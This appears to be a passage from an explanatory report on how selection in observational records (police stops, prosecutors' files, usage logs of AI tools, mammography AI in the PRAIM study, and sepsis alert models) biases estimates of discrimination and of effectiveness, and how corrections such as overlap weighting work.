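The reanalysis found a second selection problem in Fryer's method. When Fryer examined severe force, he dropped stops in which officers had used only milder force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of those with any force. Knox and colleagues put these stops back and counted them as stops without severe force.

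They later corrected two mistakes of their own. In the *Erratum* (2020), the estimate of how often officers pushed Hispanic people against a wall because of their ethnicity fell from at least 26 to at least 22 per 1,000 stops, compared with a naive estimate of 2.4. The *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that one table had used a $\rho$ of 0.35 for Black people instead of the stated 0.32, which changed the results only slightly.

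In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) also found that researchers who ignore selection can severely understate the risk of force that minorities face.

### When stop records overstate bias

The direction of the error can depend on the assumption that discriminatory stops are less likely to lead to force. Macartan Humphreys's note *bias both ways* gives a counterexample in which diligent officers stop many people and seldom use force, while lazy officers stop few people but are violent, especially towards minorities. The lazy officers stop minorities twice as often as white people, compared with only a fifth more often for the diligent officers.

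In this example, violent officers make half of the discriminatory stops but only a sixth of the stops that would happen regardless of race. The records show force in 300 of 800 stops of minorities and 60 of 600 stops of white people, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. This gap slightly overstates the true average effect among everyone stopped, which is about 26 points, and greatly overstates the effect per encounter, which is 12 points.

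However, the correction for stopped minority civilians doesn't rely on the assumption that Humphreys questions. With these numbers, it gives an effect of 30 points, so the naive estimate still understates the bias these civilians faced. Whether the records overstate or understate bias therefore depends partly on whose treatment the analyst wants to measure.

### A narrower question

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers can still use records made after a biased selection to answer a narrower question. In the main example, a prosecutor reads a police report about an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. The officer may have discriminated in making the arrest, but researchers can still study whether the prosecutor discriminates among the people police arrested.

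This works because the prosecutor learns the person's race after the arrest. A hypothetical experiment could change only the stated race in the file. The average change in charging decisions would measure the prosecutor's bias, whatever the officer had done.

Without such an experiment, researchers need a condition called subset ignorability:

$$Y(z) \perp Z \mid X, M=1$$

Here $Y(z)$ is the decision the prosecutor would make if the file gave the person's race as $z$, $Z$ is the race the prosecutor perceives, $X$ is the other recorded information, and $M=1$ means that police arrested the person. The condition means that, among arrested people whose records are otherwise the same, perceived race doesn't help predict what the prosecutor would decide, whichever race the file gave. It could fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the researchers don't have, and those statements were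 more common in white people's cases.

Researchers also need overlap, meaning each kind of case must include both Black and white people. If police arrest only Black people for a particular offence, researchers have no arrests of white people to compare with those arrests.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated arrests with different levels of police bias. When the analysis included everything that influenced the prosecutor, it estimated the prosecutor's bias accurately, however biased the arrests were. It understated the prosecutor's bias when it left out the officer's report.

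They then studied 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After the researchers adjusted for the recorded details, Black people were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be charged, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A missing factor about as influential as criminal history would not have changed the direction of this result, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have changed it substantially. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large bias in charging, unless the researchers missed a factor as influential as the alleged offence.

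In 1,637 drug possession cases in the same county, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates. But 62% of the people charged were Black, far more than their share of the county's residents. Even a correct test of the charging decision cannot show whether that imbalance came from drug use, police patrols or biased arrests.

The same limit applies to the worked example. If the records marked which stops were serious, an analyst could find that officers used force in 25% of serious stops of Black people and 20% of serious stops of white people. The analyst would then detect the 5 extra uses of force in serious stops, but would miss the 5 in minor stops because the records contain no minor stops of white people to compare them with.

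### The dispute over subset ignorability

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition is rarely believable for police violence. It holds if officers don't discriminate in whom they stop, or if nothing missing from the records affects both the stop and the use of force. Otherwise, they argue, it holds only if errors happen to cancel exactly, which they call a "knife-edge" case.

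Suppose officers stop anyone for assault but only minority civilians for jaywalking. If the records don't distinguish the two kinds of stop, subset ignorability holds only if officers use force equally often in both. Even an experiment that randomly sent people of different races into identical encounters would not fix this, because officers would still choose whom to stop, making the stopped groups different again.

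The two sides disagree less about prosecutors than about police officers. A prosecutor who works only from a file cannot act on a hunch that the officer never wrote down, so researchers with the whole file can reasonably compare similar cases. An officer who stops someone and then uses force may act on the same unrecorded suspicion in both decisions. Gaebler and colleagues concede that use of force is a difficult case, because it is hard to imagine changing the person's perceived race between the two decisions.

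When the condition holds only roughly, Gaebler and colleagues would make the ordinary comparison and then test how much a missing factor could change it. Knox and colleagues disagree. They prefer to report the range of bias consistent with the records, or to find situations in which race could not have influenced the stop. For police use of force, the case for reporting a range seems stronger, because the missing factor is often the officer's reason for acting.

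### Records that begin earlier

New York has started to collect some of the missing data. Since July 2024, a city law has required police to report lower-level encounters, including the lowest level, in which an officer asks for information without suspecting a crime. The Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* found that 98% of reported encounters were at this level. Officers were more likely to approach Black people than white people at every level, and the gap was larger in precincts with more white residents. Meehan and Ponder had found a similar pattern in number plate checks.

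The Legal Defense Fund is a civil rights organisation that supported the law. Its analysis relies on officers to report their own encounters honestly, and the data leave out people whom officers saw but did not approach.

*A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) linked 911 calls to 62% of 34,009 New York stops from 2018 to 2020. The record of these stops begins before an officer arrives. But members of the public decide when to call the police, and they may report one group more readily than another.

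Earlier choices affect every starting point for a comparison. Gaebler and colleagues point out that even a count of everyone an officer sees depends on where the officer patrols, and police may have chosen that neighbourhood because of who lives there. An analyst therefore has to say which decisions a comparison covers and which came before it.

### Logs of AI tools

None of these studies examined AI tools that people choose to use. But the arithmetic is the same whether the first choice is to stop someone or to use a tool, so we can infer that logs containing only the cases where people used the tool have the same weakness as police stop records.

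Suppose the stops in the worked example were face scans and the uses of force were arrests. Officers scan white people only on serious suspicion, but also scan Black people on weak suspicion. The log would then show 15 arrests per 100 scans of Black people and 20 per 100 scans of white people. A reviewer might find these rates reassuring, even though officers arrested Black people more readily on the same level of suspicion.

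The correction formula applies to an AI tool only if the outcome cannot happen without the tool. A false match requires a scan, so the false-match rate for people who were not scanned is zero. But police can arrest someone without a scan, and a doctor can find a tumour without AI. For those outcomes, an analyst would need to know what happened in the cases where nobody used the tool.

The dispute about prosecutors also suggests that a log might be more useful when someone other than the officer who ran the scan reviews the match. If the same officer runs the scan and decides whether to make an arrest, the same unrecorded suspicion can affect both choices. If a separate analyst sees only the image and a written file, researchers with the same material could test that analyst for bias, but they would still learn nothing about how the officer chose whom to scan.

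When a tool is helpful, using it selectively can make a neglected group look well served. Suppose doctors use a diagnostic tool for most patients in one group, but only for the sickest patients in another. The log will show a higher rate of serious findings per call in the second group, but it will leave out that group's milder cases. Missing test results cause a related problem in medical data.

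### Models trained on selected records

Developers may also train a new model on records of past decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that such a model can favour the group that the decision-makers treated unfairly, although people often expect it to copy the decision-makers' bias. The paper calls this bias reversal.

The main example is a model that predicts whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband, such as an illegal weapon. The training data include only people whom officers searched, since nobody knows what the others were carrying. Officers can see things that the data don't record, such as how someone was behaving. They search anyone whose risk seems high enough, but biased officers search Black people at a lower level of apparent risk.

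Suppose there are 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians with the same recorded details. In each group, 20 people have a suspicious bulge in their clothing, and half of those carry contraband. Of the other 80, 5% do, so 14% of each group carries contraband. Officers search white people only if they have a bulge, but search every Black person. The data include the searches and their results, but not the bulges.

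| What the model learns to predict | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using searched people only | 50% | 14% |
| Whether an officer searches the person | 20% | 100% |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as carrying none | 10% | 14% |

A model trained only on searched people would greatly overestimate the risk for white people, because officers searched only the most suspicious of them. It would get the risk right for Black people. If police then used the model to decide whom to search, and searched anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, they would search all of these white people and none of the Black people.

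If the officers had been unbiased and searched only people with bulges, the model would have predicted 50% for both groups. More generally, Rambachan and Roth prove that as officers become more biased against Black people, the model's predicted risk for Black people falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white people do not change.

The other two rows of the table show how a model can inherit the officers' bias instead. If developers train it to predict whom officers search, it learns to pick out Black people. If they count everyone officers did not search as innocent, it misses the contraband that unsearched white people were carrying.

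Bias reversal also requires officers to act on information that the data leave out. If the records noted each bulge, the model could compare people with bulges in both groups and would find the same risk. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers record search results honestly. Officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore contraband on white people would make Black people look riskier in the data. Other forms of discrimination, such as judging one group less accurately, might lead to different results.

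Rambachan and Roth studied models with no fairness adjustment, so their result does not contradict Kallus and Zhou's finding that unfairness persists against the same groups in models adjusted for fairness.

The same reasoning applies to hiring. If managers hire only exceptionally good Black applicants, a model trained on past employees' performance may rate Black applicants highly. But developers often train hiring models to predict whom managers hired, and such a model would learn to reject Black applicants as the managers did.

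Developers who retrain an AI tool on its own log probably face a similar choice. Suppose caseworkers run a fraud detector on nearly everyone in one group but only on the people who seem most suspicious in another. Training the detector on confirmed results from those checks could make it overestimate fraud in the rarely checked group. Treating everyone unchecked as honest would instead make the heavily checked group look more fraudulent.

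## Radiologists choosing when to read mammograms with AI

In PRAIM, a German study of breast screening, AI software scored the mammograms of about 461,800 women, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to read the images with its help. The researchers therefore had the software's results even for women whose radiologists did not use it, whereas police stop records leave out the people whom officers saw but did not stop.

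Nora Eisemann and colleagues published *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* in January 2025. The study covered 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the raw figures, radiologists found cancer 8% more often in the women whose images they read with AI. After the researchers corrected for how radiologists chose when to use AI, the difference was 17.6%.

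### The "normal" tag and the safety net

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to screening every two years. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

In PRAIM, each radiologist could read an examination in their usual software or in a viewer made by Vara, a company in Berlin. Vara's viewer has two AI features:

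- The "normal" tag marks examinations that the software rates as highly unsuspicious. In PRAIM, 56.7% of examinations had this tag.
- The safety net covers the 1.5% of examinations that the software rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the images without help. If they find nothing, the viewer shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and asks them to reconsider.

The other 42% or so of examinations had no tag and could not set off an alert.

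The safety net alert appears only after a radiologist has made a first judgement, but the tag appears in the worklist, the list of examinations waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist could therefore see part of the AI's result before deciding whether to use the AI viewer.

The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted a report from the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. Both radiologists used the viewer for only 107,769 women, so radiologists used it for about 40% of all readings.

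### Why radiologists switched viewers

During data collection, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists were choosing which viewer to use based on the tag. These radiologists first read all their normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, which has a tab that lists only those examinations for quick reading. They then switched to their usual software for the rest.

They had practical reasons for this. Displaying everyone's markings on the images in a consensus conference is easier if all the radiologists used the same software. Examinations without the tag were more likely to reach a conference, so radiologists whose colleagues used other software tended to switch to that software for those examinations. Vara's viewer also lacked some features that help with suspicious cases. For much of the study it had no synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four of a woman's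 images together.

Eisemann and colleagues call this "reading behaviour bias". Examinations tagged as normal made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the control group. In other words, at least one radiologist used AI for 59.1% of the women with the tag and 53.0% of the women without it.

The gap of six percentage points matters because only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found were in women with the tag. The control group therefore contained more cancers to find.

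The switching also meant that radiologists used the AI less for the women it could help most. The safety net cannot help with an examination tagged normal, where the main benefit of the AI is saving the radiologist time. With the AI viewer, radiologists typically took 16 seconds to read a normal-tagged examination, 30 seconds for an unclassified one and 99 seconds for one in the safety net. A hospital that compared average reading times in the two viewers could easily overestimate how much time AI saves, because radiologists read more of the quick cases in the AI viewer.

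### Results before and after the correction

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, AI seems to find a few more cancers but lead to many more recalls, with fewer cancers found per recall. After weighting, it finds considerably more cancers with slightly fewer recalls, and so more cancers per recall. A screening programme that looked only at the raw figures might have rejected the viewer for causing too many false alarms.

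But reading behaviour bias does not explain why the recall figures reversed. We can check this by adjusting for the tag alone, using only the counts in the paper. We calculate each group's rates separately for women with and without the tag, then combine them using the same mix of tagged and untagged women for both groups.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 women with the tag | 12.3 | 10.8 |
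| Recalls per 1,000 women without the tag | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, same mix | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, same mix | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The AI group now looks even worse on recalls than in the raw figures. The result reverses only when the analysis also accounts for which radiologists read the images. This is probably because the radiologists or sites that used AI most also tended to recall more women, whichever viewer they used.

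The tag matters more for cancer detection. Adjusting for the tag alone raises the apparent gain from 8% to 23%, and also adjusting for the radiologists lowers it to 17.6%. Selection therefore affected PRAIM's results in two ways, through which examinations radiologists read with AI and through which radiologists used it.

### How overlap weighting works

The researchers had planned a simpler comparison and had to change their analysis when they learned about the switching. They used a form of propensity weighting, which reweights cases by their estimated chance of having had the tool called. It has three steps:

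1. Estimate each examination's propensity, $e$. In PRAIM this was the chance that at least one radiologist would use the AI viewer, given the tag and the "reader set", meaning the particular radiologists who read the images together.
2. Give each examination in the AI group a weight of $1-e$, and each one in the control group a weight of $e$.
3. Compare the weighted averages of the two groups.

This version is called overlap weighting. It gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way.

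Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 20,000 examinations, half with the normal tag. They use AI for 80% of the tagged examinations and 20% of the untagged ones. None of the tagged women has cancer. Among the untagged women, the radiologists find 15 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 12 per 1,000 without it, so AI raises detection by 25%.

| | Examinations | Cancers found | Weight | Weighted examinations | Weighted cancers |
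|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, tagged | 8,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 0 |
| AI, untagged | 2,000 | 30 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 24 |
| Control, tagged | 2,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Control, untagged | 8,000 | 96 | 0.2 | 1,600 | 19.2 |

The raw detection rates are 3.0 per 1,000 with AI and 9.6 without it, so AI appears to lower detection substantially. After weighting, half of each group has the tag, and the rates become 7.5 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, which recovers the 25% gain.

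If the example also includes a second pair of radiologists who read everything with AI, their propensity is 1, so their examinations get a weight of zero and drop out. This is sensible, because nobody knows what these two would have found without AI.

A more common method, inverse propensity weighting, divides by the propensity instead. If a pair of radiologists used AI 99% of the time, each examination they read without it would count 100 times, and a few unusual cases could dominate the result. The researchers preferred overlap weights because some of PRAIM's propensities were extreme. They also tried inverse weights after removing the extreme cases and got similar results.

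However, the corrected figures mainly describe radiologists who switched between viewers. Of the 547 reader sets, 222 appear in only one of the two groups, and one of the 12 sites had no women in the AI group. Examinations from those sets and that site have little or no weight in the corrected results. We therefore can't tell from PRAIM whether radiologists who always use AI benefit from it more or less than those who switch.

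### The researchers' own checks

Eisemann and colleagues decided what to adjust for by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each factor to whatever it might influence. In the graph, age affects both breast density and the risk of cancer, and a radiologist's attitude to AI affects which viewer they use. Whether a woman has cancer affects both the tag and the result of screening, but nobody can observe this directly in every woman, so the analysis has to use the tag instead.

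According to the graph, adjusting for the tag and the reader set should be enough. The graph also implies 12 cases in which two variables should be unrelated once certain others are held constant, and the data were consistent with all 12. The revision log in Eisemann and Baltus's *Code & supporting documents* (2024) shows that they added the causal graph analysis in October 2024, during the third round of journal revisions. They apparently used the graph to justify an existing analysis, though that doesn't make the graph wrong.

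The researchers also ran a simulation to see which statistical methods could recover the AI's true effect despite the reading behaviour. Of the methods they considered, only a simple regression with overlap weights was both unbiased and precise enough. Such a simulation can show that a method removes a known bias, but it can't rule out other habits that affected when radiologists chose to use the AI.

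In a third check, the researchers replaced the AI with a placebo, an imaginary intervention that could not affect detection, while keeping the model's other assumptions. The estimated effect should have been close to zero, and it was 0.8%. They concluded that no confounding remained. That conclusion seems too strong, because the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points is still possible. The test also covered only the reading behaviour the researchers already knew about.

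Other changes to the analysis made little difference. Adjusting for age, breast density, previous screening and supervision left the gain at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave 19.0%. Comparing women within groups that had the same tag and reader set also gave similar results. This check is useful because not every radiologist switched viewers in response to the tag.

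### What the correction could miss

The tag has only two values, so the weighting treats all untagged examinations alike, from the slightly doubtful to the highly suspicious. A radiologist might open an untagged examination in Vara's viewer, notice a possible tumour and move to other software for a closer look. That examination would count as a reading without AI, because the researchers classified examinations by the viewer used to submit the report. Such switching would add cancers to the control group and make AI look less useful than it is.

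The safety net counts are weak evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. Among untagged examinations, the software rated about 37 per 1,000 as highly suspicious in the AI group, compared with 33 per 1,000 in the control group. If this difference remains after weighting, the AI group had more cancers to find, and the gain of 17.6% is too high. The difference may instead reflect which radiologists and sites used AI most, in which case the weighting has already corrected for it. The public PRAIM dataset includes this rating for both groups, so other researchers could repeat the weighting with three levels of suspicion instead of two.

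The 95% interval for the gain runs from 5.7% to 30.8%. The lower end would fall to zero if the weighted AI group contained only about 6% more women with cancer than the control group. Explaining the whole estimated gain would take an imbalance of nearly 18%, which seems unlikely once the two groups are matched on the tag and the radiologists.

The safety net gives a separate reason to believe most of the gain, because its alerts could plausibly have produced that much. Radiologists in the AI group changed their assessment after an alert in 1,077 examinations, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a corrected gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. This may be a slight overstatement, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same women without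 an alert.

The control group was not entirely free of AI either. Radiologists who saw that an examination lacked the normal tag and then switched software had a hint to look carefully. If the hint helped them find cancers, PRAIM understates the difference between screening with AI and screening without any AI.

### Women whose radiologists did not use AI

The software rated the images of 3,140 women in the control group as highly suspicious, but neither radiologist used the viewer that could show an alert. Alerts would have revealed about 160 more cancers if they had led to diagnoses as often for these women as for those in the AI group. The true number could be lower because the other radiologist might have found some of the AI group's cancers anyway.

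Some of the extra cancers might also never have harmed anyone. More than half of the corrected gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Finding it can prevent an invasive cancer or lead to needless treatment, and doctors often can't tell which it will do. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, but the interval included zero.

The call rate was almost the same for women in their fifties and sixties, at 56.6% and 56.4%. It was 60.1% for women with dense breasts and 54.5% for other women. Differences between sites and radiologists may explain that gap, partly because radiologists differ in how they classify density. The dataset has no information on ethnicity or income, so we cannot tell whether radiologists used AI less for some social groups. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a site that serves a poorer area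 had older software or fewer staff who liked the new viewer.

### Vara's role and outside criticism

Vara had a commercial interest in the result. Some of the study's authors worked for the company, including Stefan Bunk, whom Vara's *PRAIM* page identifies as its chief technology officer. The data came from Vara's product-monitoring database, which combines official screening records with logs from the viewer. However, the researchers published both the data and the analysis code, so critics can check the corrected results.

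Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed PRAIM and four other non-randomized studies that compared screening with and without AI. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Their main concern about PRAIM is that radiologists who chose AI may have differed from the others in experience, workload or the cases they read.

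Differences in experience are probably less of a problem than this suggests. In PRAIM, 108 of the 119 radiologists read examinations in both groups, and the weighting adjusts for who read the images. A skilled radiologist who liked AI would not distort the corrected result for that reason alone. A more serious worry is that the same radiologist chose AI for some women and not for others, for reasons that the tag does not capture.

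The review also points out that the five non-randomised studies together show a larger gain (22%) than three prospective trials (13%), as one would expect from confounding. But the trials used AI in different ways, and the only randomised one, Sweden's MASAI trial, found a gain of 29%, so PRAIM's 17.6% does not look inflated by comparison.

Longer follow-up would help settle the matter. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count cancers diagnosed in the two to three years after screening, but no results seem to have appeared by late 2026. More cancers should emerge later in the control group if AI found cancers that ordinary reading missed, but not if the AI group simply had more cancers to begin with.

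### Women who pay for AI

At some American clinics, women choose whether to have AI read their mammograms. When RSNA described RadNet's paid programme in December 2024, insurers did not cover AI for mammograms, so clinics charged women extra for it. The cancer detection rate was 43% higher among women who paid than among those who did not. The researchers attributed 21 points of that 43% to the programme and the other 22 to self-selection.

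Jampel (2025) reports in *AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening Improves Recall Imaging, Diagnosis Rates* that the raw detection rates were 5.95 per 1,000 for women who enrolled and 4.15 for those who did not. If both parts of the split are percentages of the lower rate, each accounts for about 0.9 cancers per 1,000. Without the programme, the women who enrolled would then have had a detection rate of about 5.1 per 1,000, so the programme would have raised their rate by about 18%, slightly less than the 21% in the announcement.

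The split between self-selection and the programme depends on how well the researchers could measure each woman's risk. A woman may pay because she has felt a lump or because her sister has just been diagnosed, and her screening record may mention neither. If so, self-selection accounts for more than 22 points and the programme for less than 21.

The women's payment also covered a review by an expert breast radiologist when the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the AI and this extra review, and a clinic that bought only the software might see a smaller gain.

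Women who enrolled had a 21% higher recall rate, and each recall was 15% more likely to find cancer. Multiplied together, these figures give a detection rate about 39% higher, which is close to the raw difference of 43%. So they are probably raw too, and some of the extra recalls would have happened without AI because these women had a higher risk to start with.

In PRAIM, selection hid much of the AI's benefit because radiologists used it more for women who were unlikely to have cancer. In the American programme, selection exaggerated the benefit because the women who signed up were more likely to have cancer. An analyst who knows only that people chose when to use AI cannot tell whether the raw figure is too high or too low.

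The size of the selection effect can also change as a service spreads. By December 2024, 36% of women were choosing the paid programme, and the share was still growing. If the most worried women joined first, later enrolments would bring the paying group's average risk closer to everyone else's. The raw gap would then shrink, even if the AI worked as well as before.

RadNet's later study avoided this problem by giving AI readings to all patients at no extra charge. It included more than 150,000 Black women, and DeepHealth, whose software the programme uses, says the benefits extended across patient populations. The company also notes that Black women in the United States have a 40% higher death rate from breast cancer. Even if all groups benefit equally when AI is free, the benefits could still be unequal when clinics charge for it, because they would also depend on which women can afford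 the fee.

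## Clinical alerts that depend on which tests were ordered

In the German screening study, radiologists decided whether to open the AI viewer. Hospital sepsis alert software scores patients automatically, but it calculates the scores from vital signs and laboratory tests that staff chose to take. If staff test one patient less than another, the software may score that patient later, on poorer data, or not at all.

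Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before staff would notice sepsis themselves.

### From a blood test to an alert

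The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most common warning systems. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

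Suppose a patient arrives in the emergency department with a fever:

1. A nurse measures the patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure and enters them in the record.
2. A doctor decides which blood tests to order. Many patients get a complete blood count. Doctors usually order lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and blood cultures, which detect bacteria, only if they suspect something serious.
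3. The laboratory adds the results to the record.
4. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 using whatever the record contains.
5. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, the software sends an alert.
6. Staff examine the patient, order more tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert.
7. Researchers later use the record to decide whether the patient had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, this takes signs of organ failure plus a suspected infection, which Wong and colleagues identified by a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics.

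Staff therefore influence the alert before it appears, through the first two steps. They also influence whether it is later judged correct, because a patient who never gets a culture or antibiotics cannot count as a sepsis case.

Hospitals that measure only how staff respond to alerts can easily overlook what happens before an alert. MDedge's *Sepsis mortality greater in Black than White children despite similar interventions* (2023) describes research in which staff took about as long to treat Black children as white children after an alert, yet more of the Black children died. Dr Chomilo pointed out that most such systems send an alert only after staff have entered vital signs and ordered tests, so delays could have occurred earlier. Families' access to care could also have contributed.

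When a test result is missing, developers often fill in a normal value, assuming staff would have ordered the test if something had seemed wrong. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, warn that this probably introduces bias. Such a model will rate a patient with high but unmeasured lactate as healthier than an equally ill patient whose doctor ordered the test.

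Epic found the second model's scores too variable in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, so Wong and colleagues discarded those scores on the company's advice. Across four health systems, 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

This makes a considerable difference to the model's apparent sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the remaining cases. At the University of Michigan, where the exclusions were highest, that amounts to only 42% of all cases:

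$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.301) \approx 0.42$$

Staff probably recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without help, since these patients were very ill soon after arriving. Even so, the alert will catch fewer than 60% of a hospital's sepsis cases.

### Accuracy before anyone suspects sepsis

A test order gives a model information about the patient even before the result arrives. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) gives the example of intensive care, where staff record vital signs for almost everyone but measure lactate when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation. Simply having a lactate result is therefore a sign that a patient is sicker.

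In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) predicted which intensive care patients would die within 12 hours using only how often staff had taken each measurement, not the results. Their model had an AUROC of 0.76, which is the probability that it ranks a random patient who died in that time above a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that used the actual results scored 0.85.

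An alert that relies on such patterns may mostly repeat what doctors already suspect. Kamran and colleagues tested the first Epic model for this using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time using only scores from before a certain point.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
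|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, almost the same as the share of all patients who did, so an alert at that stage gave staff practically no information. Yet a warning would be most useful at that stage, because in 85% of sepsis cases staff ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

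Part of the fall in accuracy occurs simply because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when the record contains less information. For patients who developed sepsis, the median number of orders was 22 when staff first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria.

To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. If the comparison model's drop reflects the harder task, the remaining 0.06 of Epic's drop may come from its reliance on what doctors were doing. This is a rough estimate, because the models also differed in other ways.

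Other hospitals had similar problems with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 2,253 visits, at two county emergency departments, in which the patient had sepsis and the first Epic model sent an alert. Half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients in clinical settings with different workflows, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic's claim and the Michigan results could both be true, since an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

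The timing matters for fairness because such an alert is least useful for patients whom doctors overlook. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in people who speak little English, a score that rises mainly after doctors act will also rise later for those patients.

The newer Epic model seems to have largely fixed this problem. In Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 hospital visits, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before staff acted. These results are not directly comparable with Kamran and colleagues' because the studies defined sepsis differently, but the newer model outperformed the old one on the same patients at all four sites.

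The new model's accuracy could still look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help the patient qualify as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals switched models, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so both periods could have included cases that qualified partly because of an alert.

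### Counting untested patients as healthy

The same problem affects the diagnoses that developers use to train and test models. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term disparate censorship for a difference in how often staff test two groups. "Censorship" here means that nobody can observe whether an untested patient had the illness. If $t=1$ means that a patient gets a test, disparate censorship occurs when

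$$P_0(t=1) \neq P_1(t=1)$$

where the subscripts stand for the two groups.

This difference may be reasonable if one group is healthier. Undertesting is more worrying, because it means that staff test one group less often than the other at the same level of risk, $r$:

$$P_1(t=1 \mid r) < P_0(t=1 \mid r)$$

Two groups can have the same overall testing rate even if one is undertested, because staff might give that group too many tests when the risk is low and too few when it is high.

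Developers often label untested patients as healthy because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. But this is the same as assuming that pedestrians whom police never searched are innocent, and it can make an audit misleading.

Suppose two groups have 10,000 patients each, and 500 in each group have sepsis. Staff order the tests needed to diagnose sepsis for 400 of the ill patients in group A, but only 300 in group B. The alert catches 75% of the ill patients who have these tests and 20% of those who don't, because it has less information about the untested patients. Staff ignore the alerts for untested patients, so those patients never get a diagnosis.

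| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded sepsis cases | 400 | 300 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 300 | 225 |
| Sensitivity according to the audit | 75% | 75% |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 20 | 40 |
| True sensitivity | 64% | 53% |
| Cases the alert missed | 180 | 235 |
| Cases that both staff and the alert missed | 80 | 160 |

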